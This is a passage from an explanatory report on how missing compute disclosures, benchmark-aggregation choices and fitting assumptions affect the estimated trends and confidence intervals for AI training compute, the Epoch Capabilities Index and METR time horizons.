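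The available data can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing values. Costa writes that the gaps are "unlikely to be ignorable", since disclosure is related to access, developer practice and time. This is good evidence that the values aren't missing completely at random, but they could still be missing at random, because the record includes access, developer and date. The argument that the gaps depend on compute itself relies on developers' motives, such as the competitive reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-4's details.

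### A trend with its leaders missing

The simplest way to handle missing data is to drop the incomplete records, which statisticians call complete case analysis. Quanta Magazine's *When Data Is Missing, Scientists Guess. Then Guess Again* shows how this can mislead, using a trial of a blood pressure drug. Patients whose blood pressure hasn't improved stop attending, so an analysis of those who finish makes the drug look better than it is.

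Dropping records can also make growth in compute look slower than it was. Suppose the largest training runs in four successive years used 1, 5, 25 and 125 units of compute, growing 5x a year. If the leading developers publish nothing in the last two years, and the largest model with a known value in each of those years used a tenth of the leader's compute, the recorded maximums are 1, 5, 2.5 and 12.5.

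A trend line fitted to the base-10 logarithms of these four values has a slope of 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of 2.0x a year. The true slope is 0.70, or about 5x a year, which the analyst would have found by stopping after the second year. The estimate is biased because smaller models replace the leaders, so the analyst compares the leaders of the first two years with the followers of the last two.

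The size of the bias depends on how reporting changes over time. If the largest reported model had a tenth of the leader's compute in all four years, the line would be lower but its slope would still be correct. If it had a third of the leader's compute only in the last two years, the fitted growth would be 3.2x.

Parameter counts may show the same effect in real data. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the largest reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing theirs for several of their largest models. The flat line therefore probably understates the true growth, according to the report. But Erdil's estimates from prices and speeds suggest that leading models did shrink after GPT-4, so some of the flattening may be real, and the reported counts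 alone can't show how much.

### Filling the gaps several times

An analyst can also fill each gap with a plausible value. Filling it only once, called single imputation, treats a guess as a measurement and makes the final interval too narrow. In the 1970s, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed multiple imputation, which fills every gap several times with random draws from the plausible values, analyses each completed dataset separately and pools the results.

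The pooled estimate is the average of the separate estimates. Its variance follows from one of Rubin's rules:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of completed datasets. W is the average of the variances from the separate analyses, which measures ordinary sampling error. B is the variance between their estimates, which measures how much the answer depends on the filled-in values. The term 1/m accounts for the limited number of draws.

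Suppose an analyst fills in the missing leaders five times and obtains growth rates of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 orders of magnitude a year, each with a standard error of 0.08. The average is 0.70, or 5.0x a year, and the variance is:

- W = 0.08² = 0.0064
- B = 0.00625
- T = 0.0064 + 1.2 × 0.00625 = 0.0139

The pooled standard error is the square root of T, about 0.118. A 90% interval based on a normal distribution runs from 3.2x to 7.8x a year. An analyst who filled the gaps only once and happened to get 0.70 would have reported 3.7x to 6.8x. Because there are only five datasets, Rubin's full procedure uses a slightly wider distribution than the normal, which gives 3.1x to 8.1x.

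Multiple imputation usually assumes that values are missing at random, and it takes its draws from a model fitted to developers with known values. If leading developers that don't disclose their compute used ten times as much as that model predicts, all five draws will be far too low. The draws may also be close to one another, which makes B small and the interval narrow.

Costa's sample contains little data for fitting an imputation model. An analyst could fit a line relating compute to time horizon on the seven systems that have both values, then use it to draw compute values for the 19 closed systems that lack them. Suppose the seven scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of two. For a system whose time horizon is two standard deviations above the average of the seven, the 90% prediction interval would extend a factor of 6.5 either way, even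 assuming the relationship stays linear into 2026. Costa's proposal to test a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly would help more. If METR measured all 35 open-weight systems in the sample, the number of systems with both values would rise from seven to 42, though most of them would be open-weight.

Epoch AI used single imputation in a published comparison of training compute trends in China and elsewhere, based on data from January 2025. It estimated compute for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their test scores, and dropped the other models without compute values. It found that the 11 additions "did not noticeably change the bottom-line results". This is only mildly reassuring, because a model with typical scores for its date will get an estimate near the existing trend, however much compute its developer used.

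It is also unclear how many models Epoch dropped. Epoch reports that 2,233 of 2,361 models remained after it removed those without a date or a compute value. But the whole database had only 1,429 compute values in November 2026, so more of the January 2025 models probably lacked a compute value than Epoch's figures suggest.

### Modelling the decision to report

A selection model jointly describes how compute is distributed among models and how the chance of reporting depends on compute, so it can handle values that are missing not at random. Suppose a record contains eight models below 1e26 FLOP and two above it. If developers report compute for 80% of the smaller models and 20% of the larger ones, the true numbers are about ten of each (8 / 0.8 and 2 / 0.2), and about half of all models are above 1e26 FLOP, compared with a fifth of those in the record.

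The result depends on the reporting rates, which the record doesn't contain. With rates of 60% and 40%, the same ten models would imply about 13 below the line and five above it, or 27% above. Analysts can estimate the rates only by adding assumptions. They may assume that compute follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and infer the missing upper tail from the shape of the rest, or they may look for something that affects disclosure but not compute, such as a stock exchange's reporting rules. Such a factor is hard to find for AI developers, because listing shares also raises money for larger training runs.

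A selection model also needs some reported values to scale up. The closed releases of 2026 have no known values, so the model cannot estimate how many of them exceeded 1e26 FLOP, whatever the reporting rate.

### Bounds and shifted values

Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about why values are missing. The analyst fills every gap with the lowest possible value, then with the highest, and reports both results. In Costa's sample, 19 of the 62 systems have missing values, so the bounds on the share of systems above any threshold are 31 percentage points apart. Among the closed systems alone, they are 70 points apart.

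Bounding a growth rate requires limits on the compute values used to calculate it. In the four-year example, each missing leader used at least as much compute as the largest reported model, which gives a lower bound of 2.0x a year. An upper bound requires outside evidence, such as the size of the developers' chip fleets. If the fleets could have performed at most 100 units of compute in the third year and 500 in the fourth, four times what the leaders used, the upper bound is 8.7x a year.

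Between these extremes, an analyst can fill the gaps under a convenient assumption, multiply the filled-in values by a factor, and see when the conclusion changes. In the example, the starting assumption is that each missing leader matched the largest reported model:

| Missing leaders' compute, relative to the largest reported model | Fitted growth a year |
|---|---|
| The same | 2.0x |
| 3 times | 3.1x |
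| 10 times (the true value) | 5.0x |
| 30 times | 7.8x |

If the missing leaders have about 5.7 times the compute of the largest reported model, estimated compute growth reaches 4x a year. Readers can judge whether a factor of 5.7 is plausible more easily than they can judge an abstract claim about missing data. The method doesn't establish whether it is. It also usually applies the same factor to every gap in reporting, so the table would be misleading if only one of the two leaders was far ahead.

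For training compute, shifting the values is probably the most useful of these remedies, because spending, chip fleets and release dates limit how large the hidden runs could have been, and therefore the factor to shift by. A selection model requires the probability that a company would report a run of a given size, and estimators can infer much less about that from the same evidence.

### Hiding values that are known

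A masking test is one way to check an imputation method, and *Hugging Carbon* used one on its emissions estimates. The researchers randomly chose 70% of the models that had either detailed records of hardware and training time or direct energy figures. For 312 models, they kept the training compute but hid the energy use, running time and exact hardware. For 123, they also hid the compute, leaving little more than the parameter count and chip type.

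| What remained | Median relative error | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Parameter count only | 0.99 | 1.92 |

Relative error is the difference between the estimate and the true value, divided by the true value. With compute known, half of the estimates were between 0.43 and 1.57 times the true value. The 90th percentiles of relative error were 1.20 and 1.92. Overestimates with those errors are 2.2 and 2.9 times the true value, though the paper loosely describes the percentiles as factors of about 1.2 and 2.

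This measure also penalizes underestimates too lightly, because their relative error can never exceed 1. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 0.9, and one a hundred times too low has an error of 0.99. Answering zero for every model would give a median error of 1, almost the same as the method that used only the parameter count, and a lower 90th-percentile error. The paper's conclusion that such estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude may be true, but these figures don't establish it. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale would have been a better test.

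The researchers may also have used the hidden models to fit the regressions they were testing, since they calibrated those regressions on the well-documented group and describe no separate fit for the test. Separately, they compared their estimates with the published emissions of 292 models. After they excluded the most extreme errors at both ends, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figures and 82% were within a factor of three.

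A more basic problem is that the researchers chose at random which records to hide, whereas in the real record developers choose.

Suppose closed developers train a model of a given size on three times as many tokens as open developers do. A method that infers compute from size might be accurate within a factor of 1.5 for every open model it is tested on, yet underestimate compute about threefold for every closed one. Testing it on more open models would not reveal that error. The same limitation applies to Epoch's estimates from test scores. Epoch tested that method on open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, and used it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is closed.

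Testers can make the hidden models more like the models whose values are actually missing by hiding all the largest models or every model from the latest year, much as Epoch hid the whole Llama 3 family, but every model in such a test still has a known value.

Better evidence comes from companies that begin to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that several companies disclosed their training compute for the first time in 2024. Earlier estimates could have been checked against these figures. But companies that choose to publish may differ from those that never do. The European Commission is better placed, because providers must notify it of models above 1e25 FLOP even if they don't want the figure to be public. It could compare the notified totals with outsiders' estimates and publish only the errors.

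### The growth rate of 5x a year

The same bias could affect the best-known trend in this field. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The estimate is based on models that were among the five largest. The 4.4x rate mentioned earlier covers a longer period, starting in 2010.

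A model needs a compute value to enter the top five, so if a leading model has none, a smaller one takes its place, as in the four-year example. If the recorded values are right, adding the missing models could only raise the recorded frontier at any given date. Leaving them out therefore makes growth look too slow if they came late in the period and too fast if they came early. The closed models of 2026 are the most clearly missing, so the growth rate is more likely to be too low for this reason.

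To estimate the effect, suppose the trend rested on one value for each year from 2020 to 2026, and the true leaders of the last two years used more compute than the largest recorded models. A recorded rate of 5x would then correspond to:

| True leaders' compute in the last two years, relative to the record | True growth a year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.7x |
| 3 times | 6.1x |
| 10 times | 7.5x |

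A seven-year trend is less sensitive to hidden models than the four-year example, but if the leading models were hidden and used three times the recorded compute, the true rate would still fall just outside Epoch's interval. If Epoch calculated that interval by resampling recorded models, as it did in similar analyses, the interval can't account for this possibility.

Errors in the recorded values may instead make the estimated growth rate too high. Estimates from test scores tend to be too high, and Epoch uses them mostly for recent closed models. If all the values for the last two years were 1.4 times too high, correcting them would lower the growth rate from 5x to 4.7x. The direction of the total error is therefore uncertain, though large hidden runs could shift the rate much more than this correction.

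The largest known run, Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, dates from July 2025. If 5x annual growth had continued, the largest run would have reached about 4.3e27 FLOP by November 2026. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a run of that size in 100 days with about 70% of its capacity, and fleets have grown since. No public estimate shows that anyone has done so. The lack of a larger recorded run is therefore weak evidence that growth has slowed, and the 5x trend is equally weak evidence that a 4e27 FLOP model exists.

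The choice of models and fitting method also affects the estimated growth rate. In its comparison with China, Epoch found growth of 4.8x a year for the ten largest models outside China, but 4.2x when it used only the largest. Allowing the trend line to bend in late 2019 gave 4.3x or 4.4x. All these estimates rely on the same incomplete record, and none corrects for hidden models.

Missing values could distort the comparison between countries even more. In that analysis, Chinese models' compute had grown 2.9x a year since late 2021, and Epoch estimated that they would take two years to reach the level of the leading models elsewhere. Stanford HAI warns that recent comparisons between the US and China "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not directly reported their compute. If the leading models outside China actually used three times the recorded compute, Chinese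 models would need about another year to catch up.

Estimating some trends requires more than one known value for each model. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.3x to 1.5x. A model needed a compute value to count as one of the five largest and a training-time estimate to enter the fit, which left 38 models. From this, Epoch predicted that runs would reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The 38 models don't show whether secretive developers build larger clusters and finish sooner, in which case training time is growing more slowly and the limit is further away, or train for longer, which would bring the limit closer.

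### Whether disclosure is falling

Missing values would mostly affect the level of a trend if their share stayed steady, but they also affect its slope when developers disclose less over time. Wan and colleagues compile a transparency index that scores large AI developers on 100 items, including the compute and hardware for a model's final training run. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues list training compute among the topics on which companies are most opaque.

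The 17-point fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Of the 100 items in the 2025 index, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the compilers made several items stricter. The set of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the index, reports scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney, all scored for the first time. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

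Changes at individual companies are better evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training compute of 6.00e23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, even though it had one of the three highest scores that year. Of the companies that the index's compilers contacted, 14 of 19 submitted reports on their own practices in 2024, but only seven of 23 did in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's report for Gemini 2.5 came late. However, IBM and the American company Writer raised their scores considerably.

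A company's general transparency also doesn't reliably predict whether its models will have compute values. DeepSeek and Alibaba score poorly on transparency, but outsiders can estimate the compute of their open-weight models fairly well. Compute would be harder to estimate for a company that scored higher but kept its models' parameters secret. The trend in available compute values therefore depends on how many leading models have open weights as well as on what companies publish about them.

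Delay may partly explain why none of the closed 2026 releases in Costa's audit has a compute value, so the decline may be less steep than it looks. Outside estimates often appear months after a model's release, when leaks, financial filings or executives' remarks provide something to work from, and the oldest of these releases was less than eight months old at the audit's cutoff. Epoch's count of notable models with known compute fell only slightly between 2021 and 2025. A fair test would compare how many of each year's closed models had a compute value eight months after release, but nobody seems to have published one.

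## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its intervals

Developers of closed models withhold compute figures, but anyone with access to a model can test it, so test scores are much more plentiful. Scores are hard to compare over time because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years and testers move on to harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current version, which covers 264 models released since the start of 2023.

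### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale and treats each score as a sigmoid function of the distance between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch uses the same curve to infer compute from test scores, with the logarithm of compute in place of ability. Examiners use similar statistical models, from item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

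The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

Models that took several tests link those that took only one. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini has an ability of 141.96 and scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.2, these scores would imply the following difficulties:

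- Mock AIME: 141.96 − ln(0.78 / 0.22) / 0.2 = 135.6
- FrontierMath: 141.96 − ln(0.19 / 0.81) / 0.2 = 149.2

A model that took only the mock AIME and scored 50% would then have an ability of 135.6, and one that took only FrontierMath and scored 50% would have 149.2. The models would be 13.6 points apart on the index despite sharing no test. If GPT-5 mini were unusually good at competition problems, that gap would be too large. The real fit estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together, so the quirks of individual models partly cancel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

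The scores determine only relative positions. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes. The original paper fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The spacing between models also depends on the shape of the assumed curve. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions dictate these intervals, as they do for IQ. This seems right, since a differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch one part of the scale. The order of the models is less affected, because any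 rising curve would mostly preserve it.

### The intervals before November 2026

The error bars in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how far an estimate can move before the overall fit becomes 5% worse. They have no stated coverage probability. The fit uses 1,324 scores and 253 parameters, which leaves 1,071 degrees of freedom. If the scores had independent errors of equal size, a 5% loss of fit would correspond to a shift of √(0.05 × 1,071) ≈ 7.3 standard errors, which would make the bars several times wider than a 90% interval.

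Epoch AI published 90% intervals for the index itself. A table it released in September 2026 labels them "CI", which presumably means confidence intervals, since the index was not yet Bayesian.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Distance below | Distance above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
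| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Phi-4 | 131.0 | 125.3 to 132.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 109.7 | 101.7 to 114.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Epoch fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so neither has an interval. A single interval is therefore enough to rank another model only against one of these two. All of o1-mini's interval is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130, which is good evidence that o1-mini is more capable on this scale. Phi-4 also scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its interval includes 130, so its lead could be due to noise in the data.

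Fixing the two scores moves the uncertainty about those models into the other models' intervals. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 405B both score close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their intervals extend further below the score than above it, more than four times as far for Phi-4 and more than twice as far for Llama. Several versions of GPT-4o have intervals that are lopsided in the same way. This is probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own ability is uncertain in one direction, and an error in estimating it shifts all the models near it together.

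The interval for Qwen3-Max extends 14 points above its estimate, past the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released almost three months later. The most likely cause is a small number of conflicting results, which makes the estimate depend heavily on which of them the analyst trusts.

An interval is also conditional on the current set of benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported in July 2026 that Epoch had scored Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161. By September, the scores were 161.6 and 162.5. The models had not changed, but Epoch fits all the data jointly, so new results for other models and benchmarks can change existing scores. Opus 5's rise of 2.6 points equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Its July score is only just inside its September interval.

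### The Bayesian revision

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch described a new version of the index in *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*, published on 4 November 2026. It keeps the formula for the expected score but produces a joint probability distribution over all the abilities, difficulties and slopes, whereas the older paper's method searched for the single best-fitting set of values. Epoch AI lists "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and the ability to compare models directly as the advantages.

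This requires priors, which Epoch AI sets on an internal scale before converting the results to ECI points:

- **Ability and difficulty:** every value from −50 to 50 is equally likely.
- **Slope:** always positive, with a log-normal distribution whose spread the model learns from all the benchmarks.
- **Noise:** each benchmark has its own level. The typical level is also learned from the data, starting from a guess of about 10 percentage points.

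The priors on ability and difficulty have little influence. If the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI are typical, the range from −50 to 50 covers nearly 800 ECI points, while the models in Epoch's September table range from about 54 to 162. The shared prior on slopes has more influence. It pulls the slope of a benchmark with only a few results toward those of the other benchmarks, so two or three odd scores can't make that slope extremely steep. The priors contain nothing about release dates, developers or training compute, so a rising trend in the index comes from the scores and not from an assumption of progress.

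The noise is greatest for an expected score of 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. With σ at 0.1, observed scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, but by only 4.4 points around an expected 95%. Epoch first moves scores of exactly 0% or 100% slightly inward, then draws the observed scores from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

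Epoch then draws complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes in proportion to their probability given the data, using four separate chains of at least 1,000 draws each. A model's ECI is its average over the draws, and its credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval describes the model's position relative to the two fixed models.

To compare two models, an analyst counts the draws in which one scores higher than the other. If the first scores higher in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the probability that it is more capable is 90%. A bootstrap can support a similar comparison if the analyst saves every resample and subtracts the two scores within each. Both methods compare scores from the same draw or resample, and readers lose that pairing if they look only at each model's separate interval.

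### Overlapping intervals and rankings

The intervals for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 5 overlap almost completely. Part of each model's error is common to all three, so the overlap doesn't establish that their order is unknown.

The fixed scores are one source of shared error. Suppose two models are truly 32 and 30 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is fixed at 130, so their true scores are 162 and 160. GPT-5 should be 20 points above Sonnet, but the fit puts it 21 points above. Epoch then rescales all the scores to make this distance 20, and the two models get 160.5 and 158.6. Each score is about 1.5 points too low, but the gap between them shrinks only from 2.0 to 1.9. Shared benchmarks also cause shared error, because if the index overestimates the difficulty of a test that both models took, it overestimates both models' scores.

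For two models with standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r between their errors, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂).

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(2.25 + 2.25 − 3.60) ≈ 0.95 points. If the errors were independent, it would be 2.1 points. Assuming normal errors, a model that leads by two points has a 98% probability of being more capable if the errors are correlated this way, and 83% if they are independent.

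The usual check, whether two models' intervals overlap, is stricter than testing whether the interval for their difference excludes zero. Each model's 90% interval extends about 2.5 points either way, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores reaches 4.9 points. The 90% interval for the difference excludes zero at a gap of 1.6 points if the errors are correlated, or 3.5 points if they are independent.

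A small lead can be inconclusive even when errors are correlated. Fable 5 is 0.9 points above Opus 5, and their intervals imply standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.8. A correlation of 0.8 would give Fable 5 a 77% chance of being more capable, compared with 63% for independent errors. The correlation should be high for two models with results on the same benchmarks and lower when one has mostly mathematics results and the other mostly coding results.

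### Few results and saturated benchmarks

The precision of an ability estimate depends on how many scores it rests on and where those scores fall on the curve. Dividing the noise by the local slope of the curve gives the approximate standard error, in ECI points, of an estimate from a single score:

standard error = 2σ / (α × √(p × (1 − p)))

For an expected score of 50% and a noise level of 0.1, the standard error from a single score is 1.9 points on ARC-AGI and 5.0 on WeirdML. One ARC-AGI result therefore gives about as much information as seven WeirdML results. With four independent scores, the 90% interval would extend 1.6 points either way for tests like ARC-AGI and 4.1 for tests like WeirdML. Both figures treat the difficulties and slopes as known, so real intervals should be wider.

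As with the compute estimates for Claude Sonnet, scores near 100% are much less informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to convert results on FrontierMath's hardest tier into ECI. A score of 50% gives 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The uncertainty grows about fivefold because the curve flattens near 100% while the toy model assumes constant noise. Under Epoch's formula, in which noise shrinks near 100%, the uncertainty would rise only to about 1.7.

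Which assumption is better depends on where the noise comes from. Noise from luck with particular questions shrinks near 100%, because a model that gets almost everything right has little room to vary. Faulty questions and wrong answer keys cause errors that don't shrink in this way. Epoch corrects for the faults it knows about. After finding errors in 43% of the questions in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, it rescaled the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. Without the correction, a model that solved every valid question would have scored 57%, and with a slope of 0.2 the index would have placed it only 1.4 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Undiscovered faults still lower capability estimates in this way.

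The hardest benchmarks cause the opposite error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that their estimated difficulties are probably too high, since few models have scored well on them yet and most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may be rated too highly until more results correct the estimate.

Epoch now includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and known faults. A model that passes keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. The rule is sensible, because scores of nearly 100% on every test would set a lower limit on a model's ability but no useful upper limit. However, a very strong new model could be missing from the index until somebody runs harder tests on it. The chance that a model's capability estimate is missing therefore depends on the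 capability itself, as with undisclosed compute.

### Which scores become public

Developers choose which results to publish, and Epoch acknowledges that they may choose the flattering ones. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks that would individually give ability estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. If it publishes only the best five, the average of their estimates will be about 3 points too high, which is as large as the half-width of the intervals at the top of Epoch's September table. The five published results will also be closer together than all ten would be, so the interval will be narrower as well as higher.

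A Bayesian fit doesn't correct this, because the model treats the absence of a score as uninformative. To address the problem, Epoch collects scores whose publication doesn't depend on the result. It runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards, including METR's measure of time horizons. Scores for the other 14 come from developers' reports, and most of these benchmarks are older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Selective publication should therefore distort estimates for older models more than for recent ones. It may still affect recent models indirectly, since older models help determine the benchmark difficulties that link the scale together.

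When a model has results at several settings, such as low and high reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark, because the index is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. If four settings are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Near the middle of the curve, that adds 0.6 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. The bias affects rankings when testers try more settings for some models than for others.

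Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which raises a model's scores more than its general ability. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If they do, closed models are further ahead than the index shows. The intervals don't reflect this, because a model tuned to many benchmarks at once gets consistently high scores.

### One ability or several

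A single number measures capability well only if models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others, which is broadly true. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the fitted values explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several doing worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

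The order of the leading models can therefore depend on the subject. Epoch AI's page *Alexander Barry*, which lists Barry's work, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A precise interval for the general score would not help a company that only wants a model for programming.

These patterns also make the intervals too narrow. The statistical model assumes that a score's deviation from the curve is independent of the deviations on other benchmarks, but an AI model that scores higher than predicted on one coding test will probably do so on the next. If ten deviations have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 1.9 times what it would be if they were independent. The independence assumption also makes the choice of benchmarks matter. According to the original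 paper, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, and the weights on the four abilities vary by benchmark. The four-ability index predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional index.

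The extra detail requires more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks have results, partly because each reasoning setting counts as a separate test-taker. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the statistical model has to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit converged on two different sets of axes.

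The researchers added two assumptions to resolve this. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and made it more likely, though not certain, that each release in a model family improves on the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes. The second assumption builds some progress into the scores of models with few results, which is a problem because the researchers then use those scores to forecast progress. They reduce this problem by forecasting mainly from models whose abilities the data determine fairly well.

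Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution, which explains the scores equally well. It places the human groups lower on practical tasks and higher on abstract puzzles, and also moves 18 older or smaller models. The leading AI models stay in about the same place, so the disagreement hardly affects their ranking, but it does affect how they compare with people. On abstract puzzles, the best models have probably passed the average person in the six-run solution but not in the four-run solution. On practical tasks, AI models pass committees of experts by mid-2027 in the six-run solution, while in the four-run solution they are about to pass every human group.

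A run tends to stay in whichever solution it reaches first, so the split between the runs depends partly on where they started. It therefore doesn't mean that the main solution has a 60% probability. Averaging all ten runs could place a human group at a level that neither solution supports. The researchers report the solutions separately and base their headline dates on the larger group of runs.

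Epoch's index has only one ability for each model, which leaves much less room for rival solutions. Its software also checks that the four chains agree before accepting a fit. That check can catch a second solution only if at least one chain reaches it and another doesn't. If each chain had a 40% chance of reaching a second solution, all four would still agree about 15% of the time. If the chance were 10%, all four would miss it about two times in three.

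Human results on long practical tasks would help more than running older question-answering tests on current models. The human levels on the practical-task axis rest on a handful of measurements, and the two solutions differ most on those levels. The researchers suggest running the older tests because no frontier model has results on the eight benchmarks that most clearly define the question-answering axis. But earlier models already scored around 90% on most of those benchmarks, so new results would probably confirm that current models do well without showing how much better they are.

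## METR's time horizons and the choices behind their intervals

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Hours are easier to interpret than the points on Epoch's index, which have no meaning outside it, but they bring their own uncertainties. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the measure's main authors wrote that the time horizon is not how long a model can work independently, and that many people overstate its precision.

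### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Time people on each task. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts. Where it had no usable times, it relied on an expert's estimate.
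2. Run the model on each task about eight times and score every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The tasks range from picking out a certain type of file, which takes a person three seconds, to software projects of up to 30 hours. The fitted curve is

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

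where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two parameters, as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures from March 2026 give a 50% horizon of 12 hours and imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 98% of attempts at one-minute tasks, 56% at eight-hour tasks and 37% at 30-hour tasks. These rates are averages, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower than the average for tasks of that length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third.

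METR calculates a 95% confidence interval by bootstrap, resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The interval shows how much the horizon might change if METR had built a different set of tasks of the same kind.

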